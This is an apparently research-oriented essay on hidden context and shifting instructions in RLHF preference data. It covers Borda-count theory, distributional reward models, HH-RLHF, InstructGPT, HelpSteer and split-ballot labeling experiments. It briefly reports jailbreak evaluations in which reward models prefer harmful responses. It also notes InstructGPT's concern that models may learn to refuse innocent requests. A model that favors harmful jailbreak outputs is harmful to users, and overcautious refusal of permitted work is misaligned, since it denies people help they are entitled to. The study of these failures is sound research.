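*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model trained on it. The annotator's identity is hidden context in most datasets, and the instruction becomes hidden context when someone pools labels collected under different instructions. The paper gives an example involving identity, in which a college admissions chatbot learns from students' feedback. Most of the students are too well off to want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although the students who need them would benefit a great deal.

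They proved that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For $n$ possible responses,

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

This is the average probability that a response beats an alternative, where a comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

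The proof uses the fact that training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, match its observed wins, apart from a small correction for regularization. A response's predicted total rises with its own score, so a response with more observed wins must get a higher score.

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car without the key. One response gives full instructions, another gives partial help by explaining how to get a locksmith or roadside service, and a third refuses. The table lists each response's value under each instruction, and annotators always choose the response with the higher value.

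| Response | Value for helpfulness | Value for harmlessness | Average value, 60% helpfulness labels | Borda, 60% helpfulness labels | Borda, 40% helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.567 | 0.433 |
| Partial help | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.433 | 0.567 |

With 60% helpfulness labels, full compliance beats both other responses 60% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567. Partial help beats full compliance 40% of the time and refusal 60% of the time, so its count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.500. Full compliance wins, even though partial help is nearly the best response under both instructions and has by far the highest average value. With 40% helpfulness labels, refusal wins. Partial help scores 0.500 at every mixture, so it can at best tie, which happens when the labels are split evenly.

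The only difference between the two mixtures is how many labels the developer happened to collect under each instruction.

The example depends on annotators being perfectly consistent. If they made more mistakes when two values were close, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they would often choose partial help over the response worth one point more. With the same values and 60% helpfulness labels, partial help would then win, with a Borda count of 0.590 against 0.513 for full compliance. The frequency of mistakes gives some information about how much better one response is than another, which is missing when choices are perfectly consistent.

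A better training method can't fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In their proof, response A is always worth 0. In one case, B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Each response wins half the comparisons in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which response is better on average.

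The mathematics is the same whether the hidden context is a person's values or an instruction, so an auditor needs the records to tell which it was.

### Can a reward model detect the missing instruction?

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and predicts choices with

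$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides probability among ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide range is meant to show that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response. More data would not necessarily narrow it.

To summarize a whole dataset, they calculate

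$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within responses}}$$

A value near 1 means that the prompt and response explain nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value means that hidden context explains more of it.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF using Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. With the ten-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest for the combined labels, so the method detected the missing information.

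But $r^2$ was 0.53 for combined labels in one version and for harmlessness labels alone in the other, so an auditor can't treat a single value as a sign of mixed instructions. The auditor would need to compare it with the value for labels known to come from one instruction. Even then, a low value could come from differences between people or from unstable answers.

The researchers also tested whether mixed instructions make a model easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human labels about which response was more helpful. For the "cautious" rows, they scored each response at the first percentile of its range, so that responses with a wide range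 of scores did worse.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

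Cautious scoring with ten scores roughly halved the standard combined model's failure rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, since both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did when used without cautious scoring. Cautious scoring is a safety policy and doesn't recover what annotators wanted. If the hidden context were a real difference in taste, the same rule would penalize responses that some people love and others dislike.

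These results come from a modified version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, the models scored responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness. The instruction wasn't really hidden, because it could be inferred from the prompt. Bai and colleagues had suspected that their own reward models did something similar.

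To hide which instruction produced each label, Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the human workers, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had. Its helpfulness prompt closely followed Anthropic's expanded instructions but left out the sentence about politely refusing inappropriate requests. This omission probably made the two instructions conflict more than they had for the human workers. The experiment is good evidence that hidden instructions can cause these problems, but the effect in the original data could be much smaller.

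### How InstructGPT's instructions changed

HH-RLHF at least keeps the labels from its two main instructions in separate subsets. The changes in OpenAI's InstructGPT project are harder to trace. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first in the training labels, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and this was one of several changes. Ouyang and colleagues write that the instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they gave feedback, changed what they asked about each response, fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure.

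"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" put helpfulness first during training because teaching the model to refuse some requests raised problems that the researchers left to later work. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. The final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the researchers explain, that was what they really cared about.

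Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and one response provides it while another declines. The same contractor should prefer the note under the training rule but should probably prefer the refusal under the evaluation rule.

Ouyang and colleagues reprint excerpts from the labeling instructions for their final evaluations, but they describe the priority used for the training labels without quoting those instructions. An auditor who assumed that the excerpts applied to the whole project would get the priority in the training data backwards.

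OpenAI used another rule when it tested for toxic language. Contractors read the beginning of a sentence and ranked several continuations by how respectful, plausible and non-toxic they were. If all the continuations were plausible, contractors had to give more weight to differences in toxicity than to how well the text continued. These rankings therefore measure something different from rankings of general quality, even if the same person made both.

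The questions about individual responses also changed. Contractors at first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. It asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The rate of "harmful" responses, if tracked across the project, would probably jump at that point even if the responses and the contractors' views had stayed the same.

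Asking annotators whether the instructions were clear wouldn't reveal any of this, because each version can be clear and still require something different from the one before it. All 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions were clear.

### Instruction subsets in research on diverse preferences

Researchers who study how to serve people with different values need data in which preferences conflict. HH-RLHF is a convenient source because it is public and has two sets of labels that conflict strongly. But many of the same workers may have produced both sets, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the preferences of two groups of users.

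Some later papers avoid the problem. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives for one model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies different types of user and takes prompts and responses from both subsets, but it replaces the original labels with the choices of three simulated users. One prefers long text, one short and one medium-length.

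*PERSONA* (2024), which introduces a test of how well models serve people with different views, criticizes other evaluations for relying on "simple bimodal datasets, such as HH-RLHF" that don't represent the real distribution of opinion. This suggests that some researchers have used HH-RLHF's two subsets as a stand-in for diverse views. But the criticism doesn't identify a study that described the subsets as two groups of users, so it isn't evidence that anyone did.

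Other researchers pool the data, as in *CLHA*, which merges the training comparisons from all four subsets. Anyone who does this can keep the subset name as an extra column, which records which of the two main instructions applied to each comparison. The instruction can then be given to a reward model as an input. The subset name doesn't show which labels came after the Slack message or which workers had read the sentence about refusing.

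## Sort the existing disagreements by likely cause

Annotators disagree even when they work from the same version of the instructions. To find out what they disagree about, researchers can read a sample of disputed pairs and assign each pair one or more likely causes from a fixed list. This coding shows how the responses in disputed pairs differed, but it is much weaker evidence of why annotators disagreed about them.

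### Drawing the sample

1. Start from every individual label, before anyone has removed outliers or taken a majority vote.
2. Define a dispute: how many annotators must disagree, and how strongly.
3. Draw a random sample of disputed pairs and, for comparison, a random sample of agreed ones. If the instructions changed, sample from each version separately.
4. Develop the list of causes on one batch. Then have at least two coders apply it independently to a new batch, with the guidelines in front of them and "cannot tell" as an option.
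5. Measure how well the coders agree, and report the margin of error.

Anyone who samples disagreements from the original release of HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, will miss the strongest ones, because they were removed before publication. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators hired through Scale AI rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the response pair if these still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole process, NVIDIA and Scale AI threw out about half of all annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with others. The paper acknowledges that some of these differences could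 reflect individual preferences.

The share of disputed pairs also depends on the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator independently picks the same response 80% of the time. Three annotators will be unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and four with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41. Adding a fourth annotator therefore raises the share of disputed pairs from 48% to 59% without any change in the annotators' preferences.

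Which pairs end up in the sample depends partly on the answer format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, once by rating each response separately and once by comparing the two. Two people judged each pair. Only about a quarter of the pairs with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format, so some of this mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency. Still, an auditor can't assume that a pair disputed in one format would also be disputed in another.

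### Ten causes in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) coded disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and released the individual labels, which had previously been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and either marked one response as slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. The pool of 189 annotators came from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants.

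HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 pairs before filtering, each rated by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. Because the annotators rated the responses independently, the researchers treated the gap between an annotator's two ratings as that annotator's preference. A one-point gap counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

Annotators diverged on 39% of response pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference. The two datasets had different prompts, answer formats and numbers of annotators, so these figures don't show that MultiPref's annotators had more varied tastes.

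The researchers developed their list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the user's request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
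| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

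One pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why it has so many more disputes about refusals.

Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check their agreement. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with a distance measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. If one coder chose verbosity and another chose verbosity and format, this is counted as complete disagreement in kappa and as two-thirds of complete disagreement under the distance measure.

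This is moderate agreement among people from the team that wrote the list, so the percentages in the table are rough. Sampling adds more uncertainty, since even with 100 coded pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about ten points.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models notice disputes. They trained models based on Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the gap between the scores of the two responses on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. Its average gap was:

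- 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better response
- 1.22 when their preferences diverged
- 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred each response
- 0.86 when most annotators rated the two responses equally

The model scored sharply disputed pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones, whereas a model that accounted for disagreement would score them more like ties. One reason is that aggregation can turn a three-to-one majority and a unanimous vote into the same training label. But training on every individual label didn't fix the problem.

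The researchers then checked whether a small gap in scores could at least identify disputes. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't diverge. Ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Models that predict a range of scores did better. The researchers adapted the mean-and-deviation model of Siththaranjan and colleagues to learn also from ties and the strength of each preference. The adapted model predicts a tie when the two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference above that. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.549 and 0.573 for the earlier method. A model that predicted the spread of annotators' ratings across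 the five points reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

Such a model could help an auditor decide which single-label pairs to send to more annotators. But its scores are modest, so it would still miss many disputes, and it can't identify their causes.

Language models that judge other models' responses are also too decisive. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. The figures for HelpSteer2 were 57.3% and 64.6%. When MultiPref annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer whose policy is to refuse in such cases would get a worse score for following that policy.

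### Is it taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement results from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. They report that over 75% of disputes involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts. This is a good argument against treating all disagreement as random noise, but it doesn't establish that the non-random disagreement comes from taste, since unclear instructions can also make annotators disagree about length.

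The coding couldn't have measured carelessness very well either. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, and no category covers annotators who clicked at random. If one response was much longer than the other, a random click would look like a reasonable dispute about verbosity.

The percentages also have no baseline, because the researchers coded only disputed pairs. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so coders would probably find differences in verbosity in many agreed pairs too. The 38% and 44% therefore show how often length could have caused a dispute, which may be much more often than it did.

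### What the guidelines said about length and format

HelpSteer2's annotators rated verbosity on a separate scale from succinct to verbose, with neither end counted as better. They rated helpfulness as overall quality, and NVIDIA gave them no rule for how length should affect that rating and no scale for format.

In one worked example, the user asked for a yes or no. The answer "No" got a helpfulness score of 4 and a full sentence with the same meaning got a 3, although both had full marks for correctness and coherence. Annotators could have learned from this either that shorter answers are better or that an answer should take the form the user requested.

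However, the same annotators did get rules on length and format for another task, which was to rank two responses directly after rating them (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). NVIDIA changed the ranking rules for a later dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Length | Format |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings | Separate descriptive scale, with no stated effect on helpfulness | No separate scale |
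| HelpSteer2-Preference rankings | Penalize unnecessary verbosity; choose the shorter answer in a tie | Prefer better formatting, which ranks above clarity |
| HelpSteer3-Preference rankings | Usually no direct effect; may decide a tie | Prefer readable formatting, as part of clarity |

*Diverging Preferences* used the ratings, for which length had no stated weight. But the raters had probably read the ranking rules too, so HelpSteer2's disputes about verbosity are unlikely to come from a complete lack of guidance. Vague guidance is still a plausible cause, since annotators had to decide for themselves when extra detail was "unnecessary". The ranking guidelines also reserved "slightly better" for differences that were minor or "a matter of personal preference".

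Pooling the two sets of rankings would again mix instructions. When two answers are otherwise equal, the earlier rule requires choosing the shorter one, while the later rule allows either.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators gave verbosity as a reason more often for code tasks (38.0%) than for general tasks (31.3%). The researchers link this difference to a guideline specific to code, but the annotators and responses also differed between the two kinds of task, so the evidence for the guideline's effect is only suggestive.

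NVIDIA also clarified HelpSteer2's guidelines during the project, including how to rate helpfulness when a user's request was unclear. *Diverging Preferences* codes this situation as an underspecified prompt, so some disputes in that category may come from a gap that NVIDIA later filled. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a set of improvements that included clarifying the guidelines, removing annotators who often disagreed with others, and keeping only the three closest ratings. Because these changes were combined, the rise doesn't show how much clearer guidelines helped.

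For MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues describe the answer options and the annotators but not the guidelines on length or format. This omission makes MultiPref's 38% for verbosity even harder to interpret. But according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, each MultiPref annotation includes separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with the time the annotator spent. If two annotators gave the same answers on all three qualities but chose different responses overall, they either weighed the qualities differently or cared about something else, such as style.

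### Why more coding won't settle it

In one MultiPref example where annotators disagreed, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* uses this pair to illustrate disagreement about verbosity.

Coders would see the same prompt, responses and labels whether the annotators had different tastes or only understood "better" differently, so adding coders or training them better wouldn't help tell these causes apart. If the coders agreed perfectly, that would show only that they had all noticed the difference in length between the responses.

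Other researchers have at least put unclear instructions on the list. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, reviewed research on labeling toxic comments and sorted the causes of disagreement into differences between annotators, problems with the comments, unclear task descriptions and randomness. They divide unclear task descriptions into five types:

- Annotators misunderstand the instructions.
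- The instructions don't cover a case.
- Annotators lack the context they need to understand a comment.
- Annotators make different guesses about the missing context.
- A comment attacks someone else's toxic speech, and annotators disagree about whether it is toxic too.

*Diverging Preferences* has no equivalent category, since its "task underspecification" refers to the user's prompt, not the annotators' guidelines. A coder using the toxicity list would still have to guess whether the necklace dispute came from taste or from the instructions. It is safer to record how the responses differ and whether the guidelines had a clear rule about that difference, since coders can check both. If there was a clear rule, at least one annotator probably missed, misapplied or ignored it, but otherwise the cause remains open.

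An experiment could narrow it down. Researchers could take the pairs that coders marked as verbosity disputes and randomly assign new annotators to one of three versions of the task:

1. The original instructions.
2. A precise question about taste: "If both answers are accurate, which length would you rather receive?"
3. An explicit rule, such as choosing the shorter answer unless the user asked for detail.

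If disagreement fell sharply when annotators were asked about their own taste, much of the original disagreement probably came from different readings of the instructions, because annotators would still be free to follow their own preferences. If disagreement persisted, differences in taste or unstable answers would be more likely causes. Results under the explicit rule would show how far instructions can change the labels, but not what annotators want. The group with the original instructions provides a baseline, since pairs chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it when labeled again, even if nothing has changed.

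## Test the wording by random assignment

A split-ballot experiment randomly assigns people different versions of the same question. The test proposed above for disputes about verbosity is one example, and pollsters have run such experiments since at least 1941. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, describes simple ways to divide a sample. An interviewer can flip a coin for each person, and phone pollsters can split people by whether the last digit of their number is odd or even.

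Random halves of a sample contain roughly the same mix of ages, tastes and values, including traits that nobody thought to measure. They still differ a little by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. If opinion is evenly split on a question, chance produces a gap of more than about six points between two random groups of 500 only one time in 20. A much larger gap probably comes from the wording. Comparing labels from before and after a change of instructions doesn't protect against other differences in this way.

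### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg published an experiment on free speech. Half of his sample answered "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Frankovic reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although not allowing and forbidding are logically the same.

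Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook feature. Frankovic adds that "allow" may suggest approval, and that people without strong opinions may not endorse either word. Someone who dislikes both such speeches and bans could answer no to both questions. If so, the two halves of Rugg's sample could have had the same views.

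Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran new experiments with "forbid" and "allow" in the 1970s, and others tested the words in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The size of the effect varies between questions. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. When the same survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. A developer therefore can't use the wording effect measured on one question to correct another.

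### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey also asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, 19.3% of 719 people said it spent too little on "welfare", and 64.7% of 762 people said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The margin of error on this 45-point gap is about five points. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared these results with polls by other organizations going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points. The split was still there in 2010, according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*

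Smith found that racial attitudes predicted answers to the "welfare" and "poor" questions about equally well, so the common explanation that "welfare" is a code word for race doesn't account for the gap. But people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to think so. Smith concludes that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and bureaucracy. His evidence for this is indirect, since the survey didn't ask about government waste.

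In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski analyzed similar experiments from 1984 to 1986. Rasinski found that wording often affected educated and politically committed people at least as much as people with little education or unstable opinions, though many researchers had assumed that it mainly sways the latter. Wording could therefore also change the differences between groups. The table gives the percentages of people who said the country spent too little.

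| Year and wording | Compared groups | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, "dealing with drug addiction" | Conservatives / moderates | 67.9% / 65.5% |
| 1985, "drug rehabilitation" | Conservatives / moderates | 43.9% / 64.0% |
| 1984, "solving the problems of big cities" | College / no high school diploma | 51.0% / 49.3% |
| 1984, "assistance to big cities" | College / no high school diploma | 17.9% / 30.0% |

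An analyst with only the "drug rehabilitation" answers would report a 20-point political divide, while one with only the answers to the other wording would report almost none. Both could be right, because conservatives may have wanted action on drugs but preferred policing to treatment. These results are among the most striking of many comparisons, and Rasinski reports each for one year only, so the exact sizes of the differences are not reliable.

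### A change of tone or a change of subject

Both versions of Rugg's question asked about the same policy in different tones, but "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are different subjects. A person can consistently want more help for the poor and less money for welfare programs, but can't consistently want a speech to be neither allowed nor forbidden. In the American National Election Studies, the same people rated both "poor people" and "people on welfare" on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees of warmth. They rated people on welfare 19.5 degrees lower on average, which suggests that they had different people in mind.

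It isn't always clear whether a wording change affects only how a question sounds or also what people think it is about. In 1984, 44.2% of people said the country spent too much on "space exploration", and 39.3% said so about "advancing space exploration". The added verb may only make the program sound better, or it may make people think of new missions instead of existing ones.

If two labeling instructions differ in subject, such as which carpet answer is "more complete" and which is "easier to use", the developer has asked two questions and has to decide which one it meant. If they differ only in tone, as "more helpful" and "less unhelpful" do, neither is the correct version, so the developer can give each to a random half of the annotators and report the range of results.

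### Changing the question in a driving game

In opinion polls, nobody knows what each person really wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by telling participants what to value. Participants learned a simple game in which a van drives across a grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, an ordinary move subtracts one, and a coin adds one. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

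Two paths can sensibly be compared by their score so far or by how good the play is. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may have the better score so far, while one that heads straight for the destination is better play. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three questions, with nine people per question after exclusions and about 50 pairs of paths per person.

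- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version. Under this question, 54.8% of choices matched the score so far and 69.9% matched good play.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the match with the score so far to 65.2%, a statistically significant change.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" left the match with good play almost unchanged at 68.7%.

Everyone had learned the same point values, so the ten-point shift is hard to explain by differences in values. The wording changed how people turned those values into a choice, but only partly, since people who saw the "immediate outcomes" question still gave some weight to where the van was heading.

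Reading an instruction carefully is evidently not enough to predict its effect. The researchers had chosen both wordings by a vote among themselves, and "decision-making", which had no significant effect, had won more clearly than "immediate outcomes". It may have failed because people already favored good play without being prompted. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, and assigned ten people to each question. Neither new wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. The researchers meant one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to direct attention to results, but it significantly shifted choices toward good decisions.

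The main weakness is that the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the first question experiment, either for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a path that hit a sheep. They did this after the participants had labeled the paths, and it removed 50% of the "immediate outcomes" group and 59% of the "decision-making" group. If the wording affected who was excluded, the remaining groups were no longer fully random.

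Training had a larger effect than the question alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used worked examples and feedback to teach ten people to choose by comparing scores so far. Of their choices, 75.5% matched that rule, against 53.7% in an untrained group. Yet the trained people rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 out of 7. Annotators may likewise apply a developer's guidelines fairly consistently without being convinced by them.

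### Listing features or judging violations

Balagopalan and colleagues found that people labeled items differently when listing prohibited features than when judging whether an item broke a rule. This is an example of a change of subject in a labeling task, because the two questions were about different things. The gap was concentrated in debatable cases. In the school meals data, 37.8% of all images got significantly different labels under the two questions, compared with 63.3% of the images that people disagreed about.

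On a subsample, the researchers also asked whether items complied with the rule instead of whether they violated it, and this made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people judged the violation before or after listing the features. These checks make it more likely that the large gap comes from what people were judging than from negative wording or question order.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, interpret the gap as a sign that annotators think about consequences, such as penalizing someone for their clothes. This is plausible, but the gap was larger for school meals than for clothing, which is odd if sympathy for the accused is the main cause.

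Balagopalan and colleagues released batches of work for each question one after another instead of randomly assigning each participant to a question, so the study wasn't a true split ballot. They blocked people who had done one version from doing the other, but different kinds of people may have been online at different times, and the violation task paid slightly more because it took longer. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some of the participants. It also appeared in all four datasets, so differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain all of it, but randomly assigning individuals would have produced better evidence.

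### How much of this applies to chatbot answers

The game and the rule-breaking study show that wording can change labels when people have the same information and, in the game, the same values. They are poor guides to how much wording changes labels for chatbot answers. A "better" answer can mean an accurate, short, friendly or cautious one, which leaves more room for wording to matter than a choice between two paths does. But professional annotators often work from long guidelines with examples, which may outweigh the exact question on the screen. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists as an open question whether crowd workers told to follow a set of preferences do so or follow their own values.

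A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different instructions for the same pairs of chatbot answers. Recent studies come close to this in different ways:

- Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, randomly showed people a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared fast and cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.
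- *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* had 15 people rate the harmfulness of two prompts, each worded in two ways. Average ratings moved by 17.7 points out of 100, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The study reworded the prompts being judged and kept the instructions the same.
- *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded instructions for a language model that was labeling text. Rearranging the clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made little difference. Humans may not react in the same way, but the result matters to developers who use models as annotators.

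The driving study is probably the most relevant to chatbots. It gave people background information that changed what they believed about the car, without asking them to value safety more. The effect was modest. If we picked one person at random from each video group, the one who saw the crashes would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Similarly, a vendor that tells annotators a model often invents facts might get more cautious labels than one that doesn't.

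### Designing the experiment

A developer can run a split ballot on its own instructions with an ordinary labeling tool.

1. Choose a few hundred pairs of responses at random from the data in question, and use the same pairs under both wordings. Each group of annotators assigned to one wording is an arm of the experiment.
2. Change one part of the instructions. Keep the screen, pay, training and stated purpose identical.
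3. Have a computer assign each annotator when they open the task. Run both arms at the same time, and keep annotators to one wording. If they share a chat channel, close it or give each arm its own.
4. Before collecting any labels, write down the main outcome, such as the share of choices that favor the longer response, along with the statistical test, the number of annotators and the rules for excluding people.
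5. Base exclusions on checks done before annotators see the wording. Otherwise, report the results with and without the excluded people.
6. Analyze everyone in the arm to which the computer assigned them, including people who ignored the instructions.

Choosing the outcome to measure in advance prevents a common error. A researcher who tests 20 qualities, such as length, tone, format and caution, at the 5% significance level will get one "significant" result on average even if the wording has no effect.

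### How many annotators are enough

Suppose about half of all choices favor the longer response, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of independent labels in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 392$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a five-point difference takes four times as many labels as detecting a ten-point difference.

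Labels from one annotator aren't independent, since someone who likes long answers will keep choosing them. The intra-annotator correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike two labels are when they come from the same person. With $m$ labels per annotator, the required number of labels grows by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs 392 × 1.95 ≈ 764 labels, or 39 annotators. The table uses the same correlation throughout.

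| Labels per annotator | Design effect | Labels per arm | Annotators per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 470 | 95 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 764 | 39 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,352 | 28 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,332 | 24 |

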